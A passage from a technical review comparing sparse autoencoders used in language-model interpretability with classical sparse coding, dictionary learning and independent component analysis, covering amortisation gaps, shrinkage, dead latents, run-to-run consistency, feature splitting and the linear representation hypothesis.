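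The typical case is much easier, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that an activation has 4,096 entries and contains 100 active features out of a million, all with strength 1 and random directions. The cross-talk on any one feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If we count a feature as active when its probe's output exceeds 0.75, we miss about 5 of the 100 and get about one false alarm among the million. Fixed probes would work well here, in far fewer than 20,000 dimensions. They would do much worse on features with a strength of 0.3, which are hard to distinguish from cross-talk.

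Garg and colleagues also explain why an SAE's encoder and decoder often assign different directions to the same latent. A feature can have one direction that represents it and another that reads it. In the example above, the probe (1, −0.75) reads a and ignores b, while (0, 1.25) reads b and ignores a. Applied to x, they return exactly 2 and 1. A probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that represent other features, but it need not be parallel to the direction that represents its own feature. However, if c is active at strength 1, the probe for b returns 1.25 even when b is absent. In two dimensions, no probe can read b while ignoring both a and c.

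### From many steps to one

Running hundreds of ISTA steps for each of several billion activations is expensive. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA (LISTA), which spreads the cost of the search over a training period. They rewrote the update as

z ← soft(Wx + Uz)

Ordinary ISTA fixes W = ηDᵀ and U = I − ηDᵀD. Gregor and LeCun allowed only a few steps and trained W and U so that the result came close to the code from a full search. This is amortised inference, in which a trained function replaces a separate search for each data point.

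An SAE encoder takes only one step. If the code starts at zero and cannot be negative, the first ISTA step is ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is an SAE encoder with weights ηDᵀ and a bias of −ηλ for every latent. In the three-atom example, this step gives the first row of the ISTA table, where c is wrongly active. A TopK encoder resembles a single step of iterative hard thresholding.

Training can find better weights than these. LISTA is trained to reproduce the codes that a good search finds with a known dictionary, whereas an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, and its loss never compares its codes with the result of a search. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* defines the amortisation gap as the difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary.

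O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-step encoder cannot close this gap completely if there are more sources than dimensions and at least two can be active together. For a ReLU encoder and non-negative sources, closing the gap would require latent i to match source i exactly, at any strength, when that source is active alone. The latent therefore needs a bias of zero and a response of 1 to source i. It must not change when source j is also active, so its response to j must be 0. Because this applies to every pair, the encoder would need as many independent readings as there are sources, but the activation has fewer dimensions than that.

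The theorem does not give the size of the gap. It also requires correct codes for every possible combination of sources, but real text may contain only a small fraction of these combinations.

### Shrinkage

In the ISTA example, the search settled on strengths of 1.9 and 0.9 instead of 2 and 1 because of the L1 penalty. For a single atom with true strength s, the search minimises ½(s − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = s − λ. The penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, and more data does not remove this bias.

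Statisticians knew this problem from the lasso. In 2001 Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed a penalty that levels off for large coefficients, so it removes small ones without distorting large ones. A simpler remedy is to use the lasso only to choose the predictors and then refit their coefficients without a penalty.

SAE researchers ran into the problem again, and in early 2024 Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey described it as "feature suppression". The repairs that followed separate two decisions that the L1 penalty combines, namely which latents are active and how strong they are:

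- A gated SAE, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the two separately. One part of the encoder switches latents on or off and carries the L1 penalty, while another part estimates their strengths without a penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from the same group, gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Training penalises the number of active latents directly, with an approximate gradient.
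- A TopK SAE has no penalty, so nothing pulls its k surviving latents towards zero.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) gives this separation as a shared property of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. With the same encoder weights and a threshold of 0.5, the difference from an ordinary ReLU looks like this:

| Weighted sum | ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

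For non-negative codes, the ReLU column is soft thresholding and the JumpReLU column is hard thresholding, so the newer activation functions move SAEs from one classical algorithm towards the other. These functions remove shrinkage but not cross-talk. In the three-atom example, a TopK encoder with k = 2 and weights Dᵀ selects the right atoms but gives them strengths of 2.6 and 2.2.

### The case for a weak encoder

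Bricken and colleagues deliberately accepted the limits of a one-step encoder because they feared a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access. If they are right, part of the amortisation gap is harmless or even useful, because it leaves out information that does not affect the model's behaviour.

O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive. An activation comes from many rounds of attention and other processing, so they see no reason why a single simple step should be enough to decode it. Vompa adds that later layers can work together. Renpu Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that transformers can carry out LISTA-like algorithms, so a model could in principle use several layers to read features that no single layer can read. It is unknown whether trained language models do this.

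O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources at a time. They matched the recovered sources to the true ones and measured the average correlation between them. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary, starting with the SAE's code and improving it by search gave the best results. Sparse coding with a full search recovered the codes more than 10 per cent better than the other methods when both the dictionary and the codes had to be learned. The gap was larger with 1,000 sources in 200 dimensions.

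They then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. For each method, GPT-4o described 500 latents, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, compared with about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding by search. The researchers had not optimised the search, which reconstructed the activations worse than the SAE did.

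This result counts against the fear that stronger encoders produce meaningless features. It does not settle the original objection, because a latent can have a clear description and still track something the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the latent and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

### Encoder or dictionary?

A poor code can come from a poor encoder or from a dictionary whose atoms point in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these causes. They generated activations from known sources and withheld some combinations of sources from training. For example, source 1 might appear with source 2, and source 2 with source 3, but never source 1 with source 3. An encoder can then do well in training even if it confuses source 1 with source 2, but the mistake shows up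 when source 1 appears with source 3. The test was to decide from the code whether source 1 was above 0.5.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 sources, so the task was solvable at every size. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over a linear classifier on the raw activations, and they did not improve with more training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This should have greatly improved recovery if the encoder had been the main problem, but recovery barely improved. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own code also made little difference. The learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, so no search using them could recover the right sources. The researchers concluded that learning the dictionary was the main bottleneck.

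Results from the other method, which alternated between running FISTA and improving the dictionary, support this explanation. With up to 500 sources, it learned good dictionaries and reached 92 per cent on new combinations, against 83 per cent for the linear classifier. With 5,000 sources, its atoms were also mostly wrong, and its recovery fell to about the level of the SAEs.

At first sight this conflicts with the finding of O'Neill and colleagues that better search helps. But their clearest test of search alone supplied the true dictionary, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the dictionaries that SAEs had learned. Nelson and colleagues observed both situations in one set of experiments, on artificial data with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. They trained each model several times and measured how far the sets of active latents agreed between runs, where 1 means complete agreement:

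| Model | Similarity of dictionaries between runs | Agreement with the SAE's encoder | Agreement with orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| TopK SAE that allows negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

The artificial codes contained negative values, which an ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent. Its dictionaries differed from run to run, and search hardly improved the codes. Once the SAE could use negative latents, it learned much more consistent dictionaries, and search almost doubled the agreement. A better encoder therefore helps only once the dictionary is good. A five-step LISTA-style encoder, which Nelson and colleagues trained with an extra penalty on overlapping atoms, raised the agreement to 0.997 without a separate search.

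On real activations from Pythia-160M, the same five-step encoder had a lower reconstruction error than a one-step encoder under the same penalty (0.148 versus 0.179), but agreement between runs was also lower (0.38 versus 0.53). Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training, not to a limit of the encoder.

Other tests on real models also show modest or uneven gains from search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on codes from Gemma 2 2B for eight tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with FISTA and its own dictionary, 95.6 per cent with raw activations and 94.6 per cent with a TopK SAE. They could not repeat their main test here because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Valentin and colleagues combined matching pursuit with a classical method for learning the dictionary,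 and their results on Gemma were broadly competitive with those of SAEs. They suggest that both approaches may be near the limit of what is possible, although the benchmarks may also be too coarse to separate them.

Vompa found that the results depend on the search method. On Qwen3-4B, replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction from a TopK SAE raised the model's loss by 0.100. An SAE with 32 steps of matching pursuit raised it by only 0.041, while one with 16 steps of iterative hard thresholding raised it by 0.132. Vompa's explanation is that a few latents in language models are far stronger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes these first, before they can distort the estimates of weaker ones. All three SAEs explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance, so the difference was barely visible in the usual measure of reconstruction. Each SAE also learned its own dictionary,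 so the improvement may come partly from better dictionary atoms rather than the search itself.

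## Learning the dictionary and choosing its size

Dictionary learning starts without knowing either the dictionary or the codes, so its algorithms alternate between using the current dictionary to search for better codes and using the current codes to improve the dictionary. If the codes were known, ordinary least squares would find the best dictionary.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

Olshausen and Field's method of 1996 starts from random atoms and repeats two steps. It finds codes for a batch of image patches by gradient descent, then holds those codes fixed and updates the dictionary with

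D ← D + η Σ (x − Dz)zᵀ

where the sum runs over the batch and η is a small step size. Each atom therefore moves towards the unexplained part, x − Dz, of the data points that use it, and those that use it most strongly pull hardest.

Suppose an atom starts at (1, 0), and every data point that uses it has length 1 and lies along (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees from the horizontal. With a step size of 0.5 and no sparsity penalty, the atom turns to 13 degrees after one update, 27 after two and 38 after three.

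Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, introduced a method that makes this correction at once. To update atom i, K-SVD takes only the data points that use it and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms:

Eᵢ = X − Σ_{j≠i} dⱼzⱼ

X holds those data points as columns, dⱼ is atom j and zⱼ is the row of its strengths on them. A singular value decomposition then finds the single direction and the strengths on each point that best fit Eᵢ. In the example, it returns the direction (0.6, 0.8) immediately. The calculation must leave out data points that don't use the atom, because the decomposition would otherwise give the atom a small strength on nearly all of them, and the strengths would no longer be sparse.

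K-SVD updates the atoms one after another, so each update uses the strengths that earlier updates have corrected. When Aharon and colleagues updated all atoms in parallel, the method typically needed more than four times as many iterations and ended with a worse dictionary. K-SVD still has to search for codes between rounds, because the atom updates never switch a data point to a different atom and would get stuck on their own.

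An SAE trains its encoder and decoder together instead of alternating between fitting the codes and updating the atoms. At each training step, Bricken and colleagues passed 8,192 activations through the encoder and then adjusted both parts. For the decoder, the gradient of the squared error is −2(x − Dz)zᵀ, so plain gradient descent would change the atoms by exactly Olshausen and Field's rule. SAEs use the Adam optimiser, which also rescales each change. Olshausen and Field search for codes that fit the current atoms before updating the atoms, whereas an SAE takes its codes from a partly trained encoder.

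Bricken and colleagues at first let each update change an atom's length and then reset the length to 1. They got a slightly lower loss by removing the part of the gradient that pointed along the atom before each update. Kenneth Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues had derived the same correction for dictionary learning in 2003.

### Unused atoms and dead latents

The update rule above does not change an atom that no data point uses, because its entry in every z is zero. Similarly, an SAE latent that is never active gets no update to its decoder weights. Its encoder weights get no update either, because the output of a ReLU stays at zero when a negative input changes slightly. Such a latent is called dead, and training alone is unlikely to revive it.

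Both fields respond by pointing the unused atom at data that the dictionary currently explains badly:

| | K-SVD | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which atoms to replace | those that too few data points use | those inactive for 12,500 training steps |
| New atom | the worst-explained data point, scaled to length 1 | a randomly drawn activation, scaled to length 1 |
| How to choose it | take the largest error | draw from 819,200 activations, with probability proportional to the squared loss |
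| Encoder | none | same direction, at a fifth of the average length for live latents |
| Near-duplicate atoms | replace one of the pair | no rule |

Bricken and colleagues did this four times, between steps 25,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run. They kept the new encoder weights small so that the latent would at first respond only weakly, and only to activations like the one used to initialize it. They linked the procedure's success to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network does well because a few of its random starting weights happen to be good. They did not mention K-SVD's rule.

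Aharon and colleagues justified replacing little-used atoms by assuming that all atoms are about equally important. That would be a poor assumption for language, where a rarely used atom may stand for a rare word. A rule that replaces only completely inactive latents is safer, but it misses some useless ones. The 12,500 steps cover about 102 million activations, so a latent active once in ten million would be active about ten times and would not be replaced. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents at roughly that frequency. Almost none were interpretable, and the researchers suspected that the training process had created them.

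Gao and colleagues added a term to the loss of TopK SAEs that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This gives the dead latents a gradient without abruptly replacing them.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose X = DZ, where each column of Z has at most k non-zero entries. The dictionary D is identifiable if every other factorization X = D′Z′ with the same limit on non-zero entries has D′ = DPS, where P only reorders the atoms and S only changes their scale and sign.

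When k = 2, data points that combine atoms d₁ and d₂ lie in the plane through those two atoms, and data points that combine d₁ and d₃ lie in another plane. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of d₁. If d₁ only ever occurred with d₂, there would be only one plane, and d₁ could point anywhere in it except along d₂. A specific feature that never occurs without its general feature has the same ambiguity, which is why an SAE can absorb one into the other without increasing reconstruction error.

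Three conditions therefore recur in the theorems. The codes must be sparse enough that each data point has only one code in a given dictionary, and k < spark/2 is sufficient for this. The atoms must occur in varied combinations. Each combination must also have enough data points to determine the plane, or higher-dimensional subspace, that its atoms span. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that under conditions of this kind, any algorithm that reconstructs the data with codes of the required sparsity has found the true dictionary.

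In experiments, dictionary learning has worked with far fewer samples than a uniqueness proof required. Aharon and colleagues, who invented K-SVD, proved in another 2006 paper that the dictionary is unique if at least k + 1 data points are built from every possible set of k atoms. With 50 atoms and k = 3, that would be 4 × 19,600 = 78,400 data points. But when they tested K-SVD on artificial data of this kind in 20 dimensions, it recovered most of the atoms from 1,500. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got a similar result using FISTA and an alternating dictionary update. With 100 sources, 10 of them active at a time, the correlation between true and recovered sources rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples, although there are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sources from 100.

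Theorems that assume random codes match this experience more closely. For a square dictionary of n atoms in n dimensions, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright showed in 2012 that on the order of n log n samples are enough to determine the dictionary. They also gave an algorithm that finds it in reasonable time if at most about √n atoms are active at once. For overcomplete dictionaries and noisy data, Rémi Gribonval, Rodolphe Jenatton and Francis Bach proved that the usual L1 loss very probably has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. Training can find this minimum if it starts nearby, but it may settle in a different one if it starts from random weights.

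### Different runs, different atoms

ICA users met this problem early, because FastICA also starts from random directions. In 2004 Johan Himberg, Hyvärinen and Fabrizio Esposito described Icasso, which runs ICA many times and groups similar components from different runs into clusters. Components that reappear in nearly every run form tight, well-separated clusters, while unreliable ones form loose clusters. Icasso scores each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to everything outside it. It can also draw a new random sample of the data for each run, which reveals components that depend on a few unusual data points as well as those that depend on the starting directions.

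Early evidence for SAEs was encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained an SAE on each. They matched each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other, and the median correlation between the activations in each pair was 0.72. The same comparison for the models' neurons gave 0.46.

In a stricter test, reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched latents one-to-one between the SAEs to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at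 least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared, and only 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent would have been unique to their run. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in a large group of latents that rarely reappear, while others recur often. Icasso would sort the latents in much the same way.

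Descriptions of the unique latents predicted their activity less well on average, but some of these latents scored highly, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

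Agreement depends heavily on the setup. It fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. Agreement can also be misleading when SAEs start from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope did, which probably helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

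Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs and report it routinely. They paired the atoms of different TopK SAEs and reached an average similarity of 0.80 on language-model activations. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because the average can be high even if many individual pairs fall below a threshold of 0.7.

Thomas Fel and colleagues tried to raise consistency with their archetypal SAE, which requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, making it a weighted average of real activations. This made dictionaries for image models more stable. But restricting the permitted directions would probably increase agreement even if the atoms came no closer to the true features.

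### Stable atoms and stable codes

Two SAEs can have identical atoms and still describe the same activation differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is possible with a dictionary that has more than one pair of atoms in the same plane. Take the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two at strength 1, and also the sum of the last two at strength 0.75. Both codes are exact and have two active latents, yet they have no latent in common. A TopK loss cannot prefer either one. (An L1 penalty would, since the strengths add up to 2 in one case and 1.5 in the other.)

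This result, which Nelson and colleagues call an impossibility theorem, shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. It does mean that stable codes can't be inferred from stable atoms, so they measured both. For codes, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either.

They identify three obstacles to stable codes in the standard SAE: it has no negative latents, its atoms can overlap too much, and its one-step encoder is too simple. Their remedies add up from row to row in this table, which gives results for activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2:

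| SAE | Atoms, Pythia | Codes, Pythia | Atoms, DINOv2 | Codes, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative latents | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With a penalty on overlap | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With a five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

All these SAEs have 40 active latents. For the standard SAE on Pythia, a score of 0.40 means that two runs typically share about 23 of the 40, even though their atoms have an average similarity of 0.81. Negative latents raise the number shared to about 31. The penalty on overlap helped on DINOv2 and hurt on Pythia, although it made the codes from orthogonal matching pursuit more consistent on both. The five-step encoder, which worked very well on artificial data, made the codes less stable on both models.

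The more stable SAEs were also no more useful. On Pythia, all four versions had between 90.6 and 90.9 per cent accuracy at sparse probing, and the standard TopK SAE was best at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes if they reconstruct almost every activation well, the atoms they use satisfy a weak form of the restricted isometry property, and the latents vary enough. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Real SAEs are some way from that limit, with errors of 15 to 18 per cent on Pythia. While formalising the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that one assumption was too weak. It required the strengths of the latents in each combination to vary, but not within the subset of activations for which a second SAE also used a single combination.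 The theorem still holds with the assumption they replaced it with.

The theorem also assumes that, for every latent i, two independently chosen activations have some chance of sharing i and no other active latent. Clean latents for "short" and "starts with S" would violate this, because any two activations that share the first also share the second. An SAE with absorption can satisfy it, since its latent for "starts with S" turns off on "short". The theorem could therefore guarantee that every run learns the same absorbed latents. Stability is necessary for recovering true features, but it is not evidence that an SAE has recovered them.

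Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute instability to the training objective. An SAE's loss is computed from one layer's activations and ignores how the model transforms them from layer to layer. They argue that tuning cannot fix this, and propose adding a penalty that makes the dictionary consistent with those transformations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the classical uniqueness theorems don't require information about other layers either. Dhor and Chen can reliably identify the eigenvalues of a linear approximation to the model's layer-by-layer computation. But the corresponding directions were worse than principal components at predicting the model's behaviour on a standard language task, so a quantity that the data determine need not help people understand the model.

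### Networks that split

Brain scans have no equivalent of a microphone count to set the number of ICA components, so the researcher chooses it, usually by first reducing the data to that many principal components. In 2010 Ahmed Abou-Elseoud and colleagues varied this number from 10 to 200 on scans of 55 healthy people at rest, and used Icasso to combine 100 runs at each setting. With about 20 components, large networks such as the visual system appeared as single maps. With more components, those maps split into smaller regions. The researchers recommended around 70 for detailed work because components became less repeatable beyond 100.

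SAEs behave similarly, and Bricken and colleagues named this behaviour feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the one of 16,384 had many more. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one atom. If so, choosing the right size matters less than it seems, because every size gives a correct picture at its own level of detail.

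In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and their colleagues asked whether any SAE size yields units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and should replace an old latent instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any atom in the smaller SAE. Adding a latent to a GPT-2 SAE tended to improve reconstruction when this similarity was below 0.7.

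By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responded to "make sure", and the closest atoms in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 otherwise. A small dictionary therefore leaves some things out entirely instead of summarizing every cluster.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first to test whether latents could be broken down. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.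 The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

### Finer detail or an artefact

The best evidence that splitting adds useful detail comes from base64. One of the three latents responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The digit latent made the model much less likely to predict another digit next. This makes sense because the tokeniser would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so something else usually follows a single-digit token. The split therefore matches a difference in the model's predictions that Bricken and colleagues had not been looking for.

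However, the sparsity penalty favors splitting even when the model makes no such distinction. A "red triangle" latent, for example, lowers L0 without adding any information. As this explanation predicts, Leask and colleagues found latents in large SAEs that resembled several latents in a smaller one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) also reports that SAEs divided what seemed to be a single concept into many latents, and reproduces the effect in toy models.

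The meta-SAE is weaker evidence for this view than the Einstein example suggests. It explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms, so the parts left out much of what distinguishes one atom from another. Atoms could also resemble one another without being compounds. Bricken and colleagues point out that features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. Many of the same words are likely to follow a mention of Einstein or of any other scientist, so the atoms for these scientists could have similar directions even if the model treats Einstein as a unit.

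Both kinds of splitting probably occur, and we could distinguish them by their effects on the model. If a "red triangle" latent changes the output only as much as separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would together, it is a product of the sparsity penalty. If it has an additional effect, as the latent for base64 digits does, the model makes the distinction too.

Larger dictionaries have not converged on an ideal set of latents so far. Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs agree less as the dictionary grows, when they should agree more if they were approaching such a set. This is not decisive, because a larger SAE may simply need more training, and longer training did increase agreement. Reconstruction error does not provide a natural stopping point either. In the GPT-2 SAEs, it fell by 18 per cent when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, and still fell by 6 per cent at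 the last doubling, to 98,304.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task. Detecting "make sure" in GPT-2, for example, requires more than 768 latents, but changing colour without changing shape may work better with a dictionary too small to store every combination of the two.

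## The assumption that mixing is linear

Every method so far treats a measurement as a weighted sum of sources. Source separation began with weighted sums because researchers could solve them and they often describe real measurements well. Jutten attributes the success of ICA partly to simple mixing models that suit many applications, along with solid theory and efficient algorithms. *Introduction to Blind Source Separation*, an early overview, says that instantaneous mixing suits brain recordings, for example, because electrical activity reaches all the electrodes on a scalp with negligible delay.

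### Echoes and saturating sensors

Sound is much slower. If two microphones are 20 centimetres apart, a voice can reach one of them 0.6 milliseconds before the other, which is about nine samples at 16,000 samples per second. Walls then add later copies of the voice. Pedersen, Larsen and colleagues (2008), in *Convolutive Blind Source Separation Methods*, describe such recordings as convolutive mixtures, in which each source contributes several times with different delays:

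xₘ(t) = Σₙ Σ_τ hₘₙ(τ) sₙ(t − τ)

Each pair of speaker n and microphone m now has a weight for every delay τ. If echoes last 0.3 seconds, each pair has 4,800 weights instead of one.

Convolutive mixing is still linear, and Daniel Yellin and Ehud Weinstein proved in 1994 that independent sources can be separated from it if the mixing is invertible and the sources meet a condition on their spectra. Separation recovers each source only up to an unknown filter, rather than an unknown scale, so a recovered voice may sound muffled or have an echo. Assuming independence does not remove this ambiguity, because a filtered source is still independent of the others.

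A Fourier transform reduces the problem to many instances of ordinary ICA. Within a narrow frequency band, a delay amounts to multiplication by a complex number, so each band has its own instantaneous mixture. But ICA returns each band's sources in an unknown order. Unless the software matches the outputs across bands, it may combine one speaker's low frequencies with the other's high ones.

Sensors can also distort what they measure. In a post-nonlinear mixture, each sensor applies its own function fᵢ to a weighted sum:

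xᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ)

A microphone might respond less and less to each increase in volume, which makes the recorded mixture nonlinear. *Source separation in post-nonlinear mixtures* (Taleb and Jutten, 1999) showed that the sources can still be identified from their independence, up to scale and order. The paper's separating system first undoes the distortion at each sensor and then unmixes the results, adjusting both stages to minimise the mutual information between the outputs. A version that approximated the source distributions with a fixed type of expansion failed on strong distortions, while one that estimated the distributions' shapes during training worked well.

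Jutten lists three conditions for this result. At most one source may be Gaussian, each fᵢ must be invertible with a non-zero slope at zero, and the mixing matrix must have at least two non-zero entries in every row and column. The last condition ensures that the sources mix. If a microphone records only one voice, the recording stays independent of the other voices however it is distorted, so testing for independence cannot detect the distortion. *Identifiability of post nonlinear mixtures* also proves identifiability, under weak assumptions about the mixing matrix and the source densities.

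Bricken and colleagues decomposed neuron activations from immediately after a ReLU, so these activations resemble a post-nonlinear mixture. However, the theorem does not cover them, because a ReLU has no inverse.

Other nonlinear mixtures have needed separate models. When printing shows through a scanned page, the back of the sheet is most visible where the front is white, because black ink cannot get any darker. Farnood Merrikh-Bayat and colleagues modelled this by adding a term that multiplies the brightness of the two sides, and later added a filter for the blur. The physics of show-through suggested the form of the nonlinearity. Researchers know every weight in a language model, but not how the properties of a text combine in its activations, because they don't know in advance which properties the model represents.

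### Arbitrary mixing

If the mixing can be any invertible function, independence no longer identifies the sources. Jutten's example starts with two independent Gaussian variables of variance 1, x₁ and x₂, and describes each point by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ. The point (3, 4), for example, has r = 5 and θ = 53 degrees. The joint density of the new variables is

p(r, θ) = (r/2π) exp(−r²/2) = (1/2π) · r exp(−r²/2)

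The first factor is the density of θ, and the rest depends only on r. Radius and angle are therefore independent, although each depends on both x₁ and x₂. We can even give them the original distributions by converting r and θ to percentiles, and then converting each percentile to the corresponding value of a Gaussian with variance 1. The results are two independent Gaussians that are not the original sources.

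Gaussian sources cause trouble even in linear ICA, so this example might look like a special case. But Darmois had published a construction in the early 1950s that works for practically any continuous distribution. Take people's heights and weights, which are clearly dependent, and replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height:

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they carry no information about height. Height and z are therefore independent "sources" that together determine the original data exactly. Starting with weight, or with any smooth blend of height and weight, gives a different pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) calls it an "absurd case" that any observed variable can count as an independent component.

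Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how to construct families of such solutions in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and published a fuller account in 1999. Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian does not rule them out, because the false sources can be reshaped to have exactly the distributions of the true ones (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, 2023).

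Locatello, Bauer and colleagues described the same problem for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They proved that for any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of them together without changing their joint distribution. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish the factors from the mixtures. Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

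Locatello and colleagues stress that a method can still succeed if its assumptions match the data. Changes over time can supply the missing information, and so can restrictions on the mixing function. One proposal requires perpendicular columns in the function's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each measurement responds to a small change in each source. According to Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, this excludes Darmois's solutions, but nobody has shown that it makes the sources fully identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if the columns must also have length 1, the function can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which is linear mixing again.

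Replacing independence with sparsity does not avoid the problem. If an SAE's decoder could be any function, the encoder could interleave the digits of all the entries in an activation to make one long number. The decoder could then reconstruct the whole activation from a single active latent, even though that latent would explain nothing about it. A sparse code is therefore meaningful partly because the decoder is linear.

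### The linear representation hypothesis

Let z be the list of concept strengths in a text and y the model's activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis as

y ≈ Az + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed offset. This combines two claims that can fail separately. One is that the contributions of different concepts add up. The other is that each concept contributes along a single direction, by an amount proportional to its strength. Neither implies that a linear probe can read every concept accurately, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that researchers routinely confuse the two.

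Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. Differences between word vectors capture analogies, linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a fixed vector to an activation often changes a model's output predictably. These results show that many useful directions exist, but not that the whole activation is a sum of them.

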